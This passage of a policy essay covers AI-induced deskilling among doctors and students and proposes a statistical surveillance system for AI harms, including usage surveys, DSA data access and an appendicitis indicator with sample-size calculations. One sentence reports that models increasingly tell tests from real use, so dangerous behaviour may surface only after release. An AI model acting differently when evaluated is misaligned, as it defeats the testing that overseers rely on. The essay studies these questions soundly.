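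The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result. However, the centres had no record of why 37 per cent of patients were examined, so the adjustment could have missed other differences. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, adds seasonal variation and general trends over time to the possible explanations. It found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians.

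Even with AI on, the doctors found adenomas less often than they had before it was introduced. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would lower the detection rates both with and without AI. AI would still have added 2.9 percentage points, though chance could explain that gap. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the doctors had got worse, and that many trials exaggerate the benefit of AI because they compare it with unaided work by doctors who use AI on other days. This is a serious problem for those trials, because such doctors are not an unexposed group. But switching AI on and off at random makes only the two later rates comparable with each other, not with the rate before AI, so a change in patients remains at least as good an explanation for the drop as a loss of skill.

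### A contrary result from Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
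|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Their rate was higher afterwards than at the start, but the difference disappeared after adjustment for differences between patients, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 3, so a lasting loss as large as the Polish one is unlikely.

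The two studies could both be right. Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors who no longer had AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, so any loss may fade once a doctor stops using AI. If so, the loss would still be permanent wherever doctors keep using the software. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps under 5 millimetres. If the Polish doctors were mainly missing small growths, as the stable number of advanced adenomas suggests, the Norwegian study could not have detected the same decline.

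Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection did not decline after AI arrived. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal. But doctors may improve with practice over three years, which could hide a loss of skill caused by AI.

### What students learn

Experienced doctors can lose a skill they already have, while students may never acquire it. There is plenty of research on AI in education, but little of it can establish cause and effect. Stanford's AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), published in November, found 52 studies that can, up from 20 in March. Only five of the newly added studies of students took place in American schools. The review found some uses of AI more promising than others, but with caveats for almost all of them, according to Schwartz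 (2026), in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*

Summaries of the wider literature are not safe to rely on. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit of 39 meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies. All 39 reported benefits from AI, but the audit found serious flaws in this research.

*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, Stanford's March review (Fesler, Martinez Claeys et al., 2026), found that AI improved students' maths practice, programming and writing while they had it, but had mixed effects when they later worked without it. A school that looked only at homework marks could therefore mistake AI's help for better learning.

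Studies of AI tools in education have given very different results. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial covering 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms in Sierra Leone, in which teachers used Google's tutor in half of their weekly maths lessons for eight weeks. The tutor raised scores by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th to about the 60th percentile. By contrast, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) cites major studies in which students did worse when given generic chatbots or centrally designed AI tools.

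The tools and the teaching around them differed, so these results shouldn't be averaged into a single small effect of AI on learning. In Sierra Leone, teachers built the tutor into their lessons. The design of a tool may matter too, since Fesler and colleagues found that tutors that reason step by step instead of giving answers showed more promise than general-purpose tools.

### Why supervised trials differ from ordinary use

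In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. They let a randomly chosen group use ordinary chatbots and banned AI for the rest. On tests without AI, the students who had been allowed to use it scored 0.28 standard deviations higher immediately and 0.21 higher a week later, although chance could explain the later gap. The average gain across fourteen other studies was 0.19 standard deviations.

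Most of the students used nearly all of the 35 minutes, with or without AI. At home, a student can have a chatbot finish the homework in ten minutes and then do something else. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary students in which the exam losses from AI were concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on their homework as other students got the same scores.

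The average effect also depends on what students ask AI to do. Contractor and Reyes classified 61 per cent of the AI users as working with it, mainly to get explanations, and 9 per cent as having it do the work. Most of the others did both. On the test a week later, students who had worked with AI scored 0.24 standard deviations above those without access, and students who had AI do the work scored 0.24 standard deviations below those without access.

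These last figures are very uncertain, because probably fewer than ten students only delegated, and the students chose for themselves how to use AI. Taken at face value, the figures imply that a class split equally between explanation and delegation would gain nothing on average. If 90 per cent delegated, the class would lose about 0.19 standard deviations, even though the same chatbot produced a gain under supervision. Better evidence that the type of use matters comes from six experiments that randomly steered learners towards using AI for help instead of answers. In four of the six, this raised later test scores.

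Most trials are also too short to measure the effects of using AI throughout a childhood. A pupil who learns a topic well with AI this month could still, over several years, lose the habit of working through difficult problems.

### Keeping a comparison group

School systems and hospital groups often introduce tools in stages. If they randomize the order, the places still waiting serve as a comparison group. Li and colleagues used this design, called staggered introduction, with 7,200 students in 55 applied science and mathematics classes. Some classes immediately began using AI tools designed by their own instructors, while others waited a term.

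The trial measured learning mainly with supervised paper exams and compared each class with its own earlier results. The tools raised scores by 0.32 standard deviations (uncertainty range 0.06 to 0.59). Li and colleagues left out classes whose exams allowed AI and used uncurved marks. Both choices matter for tracking skill over time. Grading on a curve, for example, keeps the average mark the same however little a class has learned.

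Students in the waiting classes could presumably still use ordinary chatbots, so the trial doesn't compare AI with no AI. The delay also lasted only one term, which would reveal only a small part of the loss if a skill took three years to fade.

Regular tests without AI can still reveal a loss of skill after everyone has adopted it, provided that somebody measured the same skill beforehand. Hospitals could switch off the software for a random sample of examinations, as the Polish trial did. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28 to 22 per cent, they would need about 800 unaided examinations in each period. Detecting a fall to 26 per cent would require about 7,700. If doctors did one examination in 20 without AI, reaching that number would take more than 150,000 examinations in total per period, which only a large health service could provide.

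Testing doctors without AI on real patients may harm those patients if AI does find more growths. Doctors could instead search recorded examinations without the software, though they might concentrate harder in a test than in their ordinary work. Schools can test students more easily because a supervised exam without AI puts nobody's health at risk.

The tools also keep changing, so a result for one version may not apply to the next. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) recommends that teachers run small randomised trials repeatedly and combine the results. Its own trial found that an AI tutor improved written answers in GCSE science, which pupils in England take at about 16. The tutor's supplier, Medly, paid for the evaluation, and some pupils dropped out. Repeated short trials could show whether newer versions teach better, but they would miss harm that builds up over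 years.

### New York and Los Angeles

Places that restrict AI could provide a comparison group after most others have adopted it. In September 2026, the two largest US school districts announced one-year restrictions. New York banned pupils from using generative AI from preschool through eighth grade (about age 14), which affects nearly 600,000 pupils (New York City Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026). Los Angeles banned generative AI on district devices for all of its roughly 378,000 students (Mills Rodrigo, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, 2026).

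Researchers could compare changes in test scores in these two districts with changes in similar cities. The districts have so many pupils that chance differences between individuals would hardly matter. But with only two districts, any other change in either one could be mistaken for an effect of the ban.

Both districts have also restricted screen time. New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* bars individual screen use up to second grade and recommends daily limits of 30 minutes in grades 3 to 5 and 45 minutes in grades 6 to 8. If scores rose, the reason might be less time on laptops. Teachers in New York can still use AI to plan lessons, and pupils with disabilities can keep using the assistive technology they need.

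Home use would weaken the comparison further, because pupils can still use chatbots on their own devices (Ross 2026, *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean*). Suppose that AI use lowers scores by 0.2 standard deviations in total, that the harm is proportional to use, and that four-fifths of pupils' use happens at home and stays the same under the ban. The ban would then recover only 0.04 standard deviations, and researchers could easily take such a small change as evidence that AI is harmless.

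Officials have little hard data on how much AI New York's schools were using, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026), so nobody can check how much the ban reduced it. The city is disabling AI features in 38 programs but has not named the programs. The restrictions may also be too brief, since both districts blocked ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23 and within months their leaders were moving towards allowing it.

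New York's high schools offer a better opportunity to study how AI affects learning. Up to 50,000 students can take part in five pilots, most of which involve less than an hour of AI a week. The city reviews applications from schools case by case, so the schools it accepts may be unusually enthusiastic or well run. A lottery among suitable applicants would give a fairer comparison between schools with and without the pilots. The city is developing a "limited evaluation plan", and an advisory coalition must report in April 2027, before the school year ends.

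Researchers could learn more from the end of the bans than from the bans themselves. If the districts let schools resume using AI in a random order, and gave all pupils the same unaided test before and after, they would have a very large staggered introduction. A survey of AI use at home and at school would provide the measure of exposure, which is missing so far.

### When is a lost skill a harm?

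If a tool is reliable and always available, losing the skill it replaces may not matter. Few people suffer because calculators have made them slower at long division, and they can spend the practice time on something more useful. In the invented hospital, detection was 28 per cent before the hospital bought the software. It is now 30 per cent when the software works and 22 per cent when it fails. Patients are better off overall as long as the software works in more than 75 per cent of examinations, which is a low standard for medical equipment.

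But that calculation treats failures as isolated. If every hospital used the same software and it failed everywhere at once, no hospital would have more skilled doctors to take the patients. The calculation also assumes that the software keeps the same advantage even as doctors get worse, although a doctor has to judge the spots it marks and notice what it misses. In Poland, detection with AI was lower than unaided detection had been before. If lost skill was the reason, patients would have been worse off even with software that never failed.

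Some people also value a skill for its own sake, or for what it does for the person who has it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the medical principle of doing no harm could extend to doctors' own capabilities. New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, defended his city's ban by arguing that children need to "wrestle with tough problems on their own".

The case for letting a skill go is convincing when people need only the result and can easily check it, but much weaker when they need the skill to judge the tool's work or to learn something harder. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which programmers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar code library did substantially worse on a later test without AI. Those programmers may find it harder to spot mistakes in AI-written code. If firms also hire fewer junior programmers, fewer people will get the practice that could make them good at checking such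 code.

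## What a surveillance system for AI harms would consist of

Regular tests without AI would help detect lost skill, and payroll records linked to firms' AI use would help explain missing jobs, but each covers only one kind of harm. Several groups of researchers have proposed more general ways to monitor AI after its release. Together, their designs supply most of the parts of a surveillance system, but they mostly lack a rule that obliges someone to act on the results.

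### The published designs

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) starts with the companies that supply AI. It recommends that governments collect three kinds of information: where businesses have built a model into their products, what people do with those products, and what incidents and wider effects follow. Linking the three is essential, because usage figures don't show harm, and data on a possible harm such as unemployment doesn't identify who used AI.

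Part of this has since entered official guidance. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adopts the same three categories, and notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and a US government risk profile both call for monitoring after release. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither the EU's code nor Article 72 of the AI Act specifies how to analyse the data. Two companies could both comply and still produce figures that can't be compared.

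*The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) starts with a single conversation in which a chatbot's health advice harms someone. No record exists outside the company, the user has nowhere to report the harm, and independent researchers can't measure the consequences. Parikh and colleagues start with the whole population, including people who never use AI, and propose surveys and long-term cohort studies. A surveillance system needs company data, population surveys and reports of individual conversations, because company data leave out non-users, surveys can't show what a chatbot wrote, and a single conversation can't show how common a harm is.

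Testing models before release is not a substitute for surveillance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, found that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous behaviour may appear only after release.

The table assembles the parts and pairs each with a Victorian episode that shows how it can fail.

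| Part | Who holds or supplies it | Legal route | Victorian warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case definition | Regulators and professional bodies | Official guidance | Farr and Chadwick on deaths from starvation |
| Exposure questions in surveys | National statistical offices | Existing survey powers | Chadwick's averages for labourers, made without a count of living labourers |
| Usage data | AI companies and the firms that run models for them | Digital Services Act in the EU; statistics law in the UK | The dispute over beds and admissions in hospital death rates |
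| Linked records | Health services, schools, employers and tax offices | Consent or a specific legal power | Foul air or foul water as the cause of cholera |
| Early baselines | Existing registers | Ordinary rules on research access | Farr and Ogle on what the healthy districts proved |
| Public reporting channel | Patients, families and doctors | A voluntary scheme or a new duty | Householders who claimed not to recognise an infectious disease |
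| Independent statistical body | A national statistical office | Its founding statute, with new powers | The medical officers' attack on the weekly death rates |
| Action threshold | A regulator | New legislation | The 23 per 1,000 rule, which let the General Board act but did not oblige it to |

### Case definitions

A case definition must be narrow enough for two people to count the same events, but it can also be too narrow. In an example from Mengesha and colleagues, a search for teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's help would find few complete matches and many near ones, such as adults who died or teenagers who survived. They treat a high proportion of near matches as a sign that the analyst should widen the question.

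Companies should not write the definitions for their own products. As DeVerna and colleagues argue, a provider that reports on itself decides which harms are worth reporting. Annual reports give some idea of what self-reporting produces. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used language models to classify 9,821 reports from 1,362 companies listed in the UK. The share mentioning AI as a risk rose from 2.8 per cent in 2020 to 41.2 per cent in 2025, but only 4.3 per cent of the 2025 reports included anything substantive about it. Seven of the 9,821 reports disclosed an actual harm. A system that relied on such statements would find almost no harms, although many of these companies may have had none to disclose, and companies write annual reports for investors.

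### Asking people about their AI use

The cheapest part of the system would be a few questions added to surveys that governments already run. One question would not be enough, because patterns of AI use differ by purpose. In the AmeriSpeak survey, which supplied Parikh and colleagues' figures on education and AI use, about 20 per cent of college-educated adults used AI every day, compared with 8 per cent of those without a college education. Seventeen per cent of adults used AI for health purposes, such as checking symptoms, but the figure was 30 per cent among Black adults, 16 per cent among white adults and 9 per cent among Hispanic adults. Researchers studying bad medical advice would therefore look at the wrong groups if they relied on a question about general use.

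Parikh and colleagues suggest measuring whether people have access to AI, which tools they use, how intensively and for what purpose they use them, and how much they depend on them. The questions then have to keep the same wording from one survey to the next. A March 2026 poll cited by DeVerna and colleagues found that about a third of US adults used AI for health information or advice, roughly twice the AmeriSpeak figure from 2025. Use may have doubled, or the surveys may have asked about different things.

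Company logs cannot replace these surveys, because they leave out non-users and count accounts rather than people, and one person may have accounts with several companies. But people misjudge how much time they spend online, so Parikh and colleagues recommend checking some survey answers against usage recorded on respondents' phones. Survey results for small groups are also imprecise. The highest rate of daily use in AmeriSpeak, 30 per cent, came from a mixed group of 112 people, and chance alone could move it by about 8 points either way.

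A survey of this size also can't measure rare outcomes. If an outcome affects 10 in 100,000 people a year, a sample of 1,163 would average about 0.1 cases a year. The survey therefore measures exposure, and registers count the outcomes. Parikh and colleagues know of no nationally representative survey that links AI use to health outcomes.

People cannot report ambient exposure they don't know about, such as an insurer's use of AI to assess their claim. Institutions could disclose it, but outsiders can sometimes measure it without disclosure. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) looks for signs of AI assistance in public documents from Chinese and American authorities. It proposes repeating the analysis every month on a fixed set of sources, with selection rules published in advance. The method can track broad trends, but it is too uncertain to show that AI wrote a particular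 document. AI-written text is also weak evidence that AI made the underlying decision.

### Usage data and the Digital Services Act

AI companies hold the most detailed records of AI use. Stein and colleagues list figures that governments could request from them, including the number of users, usage by industry and region, the purposes of requests, and minutes of downtime per month. Regional figures would let researchers compare places where use grew quickly with similar places where it grew slowly. Outage data could help them detect lost skills, because outages are among the few times when people who rely on AI have to work without it.

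Europe has begun to create a legal route to such data. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places extra duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot to receive such a designation (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*).

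Article 40(4) of the DSA will then let approved researchers request OpenAI's internal data to study "systemic risks", which include harm to minors and to physical and mental well-being. They apply through a national regulator, which for ChatGPT is Ireland's. According to *Post-Post-API Age* (2025), researchers outside the EU can also apply if they belong to a non-profit institution and study risks to the EU.

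It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the DSA designation covers. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Many conversations involve no web search, but Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. The answer matters for mental health because a depressed teenager may talk to ChatGPT for months without searching for anything.

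Researchers also have to specify the data they want without knowing what the company stores, as *The Great Data Standoff* (2025) describes. Published catalogues of the available data would help, and companies told the Commission in May 2026 that they were working on them. By then regulators had received 49 applications, mostly for social media data, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Time to Deliver* calculates that approval can take up to 175 working days, or close to nine months.

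Researchers can use a simpler route for data that are already public. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, tells researchers in *Vetted Researcher Data Access* to check first whether such data would be enough. Public data would rarely be enough for chatbots, because most conversations are private.

Some platforms have suggested that researchers state their hypotheses and let the company test them, according to *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025). Sentinel, the American drug-safety system, works similarly, but the regulator writes the analysis program, and the insurers who run it didn't make the drug. A chatbot company that tested its own product would control both the data and the analysis, so it would need at least an outside auditor.

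Outside the EU, access has generally become harder. Boutopoulou, who works for a publicly funded UK taskforce on the problem, notes in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (2026) that Twitter withdrew its free research access in 2023 and Meta closed its transparency tool CrowdTangle in 2024. Britain does have a promising way to collect basic figures. Stein and colleagues point out that the Digital Economy Act 2017 lets the Office for National Statistics require businesses to answer its surveys. A quarterly question about British users would suit these surveys well, though it might be difficult to make a company based abroad answer.

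No company can supply complete usage figures for models that anyone can download. A large cloud provider may run such a model for thousands of customers and could report its use, but people can also run one on their own computers. Surveys are the only practical way to count the people who do.

### Linking records and protecting privacy

Connecting exposure with harm requires matching AI use to health records, exam results or earnings, much as the General Board of Health matched cholera deaths to water companies' customers. The easiest way to do this now is to add questions about AI to a survey whose answers a statistical office can already link to registers, as the Danish study of chatbots and earnings did. Schools would supply results from supervised exams, and tax offices would supply earnings data.

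Companies may be able to do some of this before any public body can. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in early 2026, and Parikh and colleagues note that it combines users' conversations with their medical records and data from wearable devices. The combined data could reveal a harm early, but only among people who chose to connect their records, and only OpenAI could detect it unless outsiders also had access.

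Privacy is a serious objection, because people tell chatbots things they would not tell a doctor. A leak could expose someone's illness to an employer or insurer. But most of the system does not need the text of conversations. To test whether chatbot users do worse in some respect, a statistical office needs only people's answers about their chatbot use and records of the outcome. It can remove names after matching the two, keep the linked file on its own computers and publish only totals that cover too many people to identify anyone.

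Some questions do require reading the conversations, such as whether the chatbot or the user first raised a dangerous idea. Stein and colleagues suggest that people could donate theirs, but acknowledge that this biases the sample. Those who agree may differ from those who refuse, and people who know a researcher will read their messages may write differently.

Privacy law can also limit which denominators are available. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), from the board of European data protection authorities, advise platforms not to store users' ages permanently on the basis of the DSA's child-protection rules alone. This is a sensible limit on collecting personal data, but a company may then be unable to say how many of its users are 15, and a survey would have to supply the figure.

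### Baselines for a product that keeps changing

Hospital, school and employment records already contain baselines from before chatbots, which will stay usable as long as nobody changes the codes or deletes the files. Exposure to AI has to be measured as it happens, because nobody can go back and ask a representative sample how often they used AI in 2023. Researchers should therefore start asking about newer products, such as agents that act on a person's behalf, while most people still don't use them.

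Updates to a chatbot can also make harms harder to detect. If a harmful version is online for one month out of three, the quarterly average shows only a third of its effect, and detecting an effect a third as large takes about nine times as many people. If the company published the date of each update, researchers could compare individual months and treat the update as a natural experiment.

### A reporting channel and an office to publish the results

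A doctor may immediately notice a rare and unusual harm that surveys and registers are slow to reveal. DeVerna and colleagues describe a 60-year-old man who asked ChatGPT how to remove chloride from his diet and replaced table salt with sodium bromide. He went to hospital with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors treated him for days before learning that he had consulted ChatGPT, and they could not retrieve the conversation.

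A public channel would give such doctors somewhere to send a report. DeVerna and colleagues also want people to have a right to access their own health conversations, so they can show a clinician what the chatbot wrote. Stein and colleagues mention a similar idea, an ombudsman for complaints about AI. Reports can reveal distinctive harms like bromide poisoning, but a patient wrongly reassured by a chatbot would seldom send one.

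An official body would also have to combine the evidence. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU's incident reports go to different authorities, none of which has a mandate to combine or publish them. Without official figures, people rely on informal ones. Abraham and colleagues give the example of a blog post from the AI Incident Database that called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a *Guardian* headline attributed a similar claim to a "study".

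Neither of the existing international efforts collects quarterly figures from hospitals or companies. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al., 2026) reviews published research, makes no policy recommendations, and narrowed its 2026 edition to risks from the most capable systems. The UN (2026) released a preliminary report from its scientific panel in July and expects the first full report in 2027.

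A national statistical office is better suited to the task. It already runs surveys, protects confidential records and publishes on fixed dates, and Britain's receives regular totals from payment companies. The office would need funding that did not depend on its findings, since Stein and colleagues warn that industry-funded monitoring can be of low quality. It should also publish enough detail for critics to recalculate its results.

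### One harm in full

The following hypothetical specification covers false reassurance about symptoms, one of the harms that DeVerna and colleagues fear. An inflamed appendix can burst if treatment comes too late, and surgeons can see whether it has burst. Some appendixes burst early whatever the patient does, so no single case proves that AI advice delayed treatment.

| Element | Specification |
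|---|---|
| Harm | People with appendicitis reach hospital later because AI reassured them |
| Unit | One hospital admission for appendicitis |
| Exposure | The patient, or someone helping them, asked an AI system about the symptoms before coming in |
| Numerator | Admissions in which a scan or operation shows a burst appendix |
| Denominator | All admissions for appendicitis in the participating hospitals |
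| Baseline | Patients in the same quarter who did not ask AI, standardised for age, sex, language and access to care; also the share among all patients in 2015–19 |
| Frequency | Every three months |
| Owner | The statistical office calculates the rates; the health regulator responds |
| Trigger | In two consecutive quarters, a burst appendix is more common among patients who asked AI, by more than chance would usually explain |
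| Required action | The regulator obtains the companies' data, convenes independent experts, and publishes a decision with reasons within three months |

Staff should ask patients on arrival whether they consulted an AI, before anyone knows whether the appendix has burst, because patients who learn that it has may search harder for something to blame. Staff should also ask about search engines and telephone advice lines, so that AI users can be compared with people who sought other advice. That comparison is fairer than one with all other patients, because people who seek advice at home may have milder pain than those who go straight to hospital.

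This indicator can reveal benefits as well as harms. In a poll that DeVerna and colleagues cite, 65 per cent of people who used AI for health advice said a major reason was to get information quickly, and 36 per cent said they felt more comfortable asking in private. If chatbots persuade hesitant people to seek help sooner, burst appendixes should be less common among users. The office should publish that result as prominently as it would publish an increase.

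Companies could still influence this rate, but less easily than one they reported themselves, because hospitals supply the numerator and patients supply the exposure data. A chatbot that sent everyone with stomach pain to hospital would probably lower the share of burst appendixes, but it would also fill emergency departments with people who didn't need to be there. It might also bring in mild cases of appendicitis that would have settled without treatment, which would enlarge the denominator. The office should therefore also track how many people with stomach pain go home without needing treatment, and the number of burst appendixes per 100,000 residents.

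### How many patients the comparison needs

Suppose the appendix has burst in 25 per cent of patients who did not ask AI, and the system should be able to detect a share of 27.5 per cent among those who did. With two groups of equal size, the usual approximation is:

patients per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is 0.25 and *p*₂ is 0.275. The value 1.96 sets a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference where none exists, and 0.84 sets an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists.

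patients per group = 7.84 × (0.1875 + 0.1994) ÷ 0.000625 ≈ 4,850

That makes 9,700 patients in total. But the groups would be equal only if half of all patients had asked AI. If a fifth had, the smaller group would limit the precision, and the total would be:

total patients = 7.84 × (0.1994 ÷ 0.2 + 0.1875 ÷ 0.8) ÷ 0.000625 ≈ 15,400

If each hospital admits 300 people with appendicitis a year, about 205 hospitals would supply enough patients every quarter. About 3,100 of those patients would have asked AI, and among them there would be about 77 extra burst appendixes. A typical hospital would see one extra case about every eight months, too few for its surgeons to notice.

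The real requirement would be higher. If a quarter of the patients who had asked AI did not mention it, the total would rise to about 22,000. Adjusting for differences between patients usually raises the total as well.

Harms to small groups would be harder to detect. DeVerna and colleagues cite evidence that chatbots' health answers are less accurate in languages other than English. To run the same test within a language group that made up 5 per cent of patients, the office would need about 310,000 patients in total, or five years of data from the 205 hospitals. It could combine similar languages or recruit more hospitals where those patients live, but it could not promise quick answers for every minority.

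### False alarms and the duty to act

A system that tracked 50 harms in four age groups would make 200 comparisons every quarter. Even if AI had no effect on any of these harms, about 2.5 per cent of the comparisons would appear to show harm by chance. That would produce about five false alarms a quarter, and regulators would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

Requiring the same result in two consecutive quarters would cut this to about one false alarm every two years, but it would also raise the risk of missing a real harm. A comparison with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the harm in one quarter has only a 64 per cent chance of detecting it in both. The office could instead set a much stricter standard for each quarter, but it would then need about 40,000 appendicitis patients instead of 15,400 to keep the 80 per cent chance.

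Both remedies work only if the office publishes its list of comparisons in advance. Otherwise someone can search hundreds of groups for an alarming or reassuring result. Repeating a comparison doesn't remove confounding. If people with vague symptoms are more likely to ask AI and more likely to arrive late for care, the difference will appear every quarter even if the advice is harmless.

Crossing the threshold should automatically trigger an investigation, but not a ban. Experts could recognise a change in hospital coding that a formula would miss, but without a deadline they could postpone a decision indefinitely. A fixed rule should therefore set when they must meet and leave them to interpret the figures. The regulator could still decide to do nothing, but it would have to explain why publicly.

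Even a well-run system would be slow. Collecting two quarters of data and then waiting three months for hospitals to complete their records would take nine months. If the regulator then had to wait as long for company data as researchers may have to under the DSA, the investigation would not fully begin until a year and a half after the harm began. The law should settle access to the necessary data before any alarm occurs.

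Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma". It is less severe when a measure is cheap and easy to reverse. After one quarter of worrying data, a regulator could ask companies to add clearer advice about when stomach pain needs urgent care. Blocking all medical questions would require much stronger evidence, because many people would lose useful help. The companies could also give the new advice to a randomly chosen half of users first. Those users could start to benefit while the evidence was still incomplete, and comparing the two halves would show whether the advice worked.
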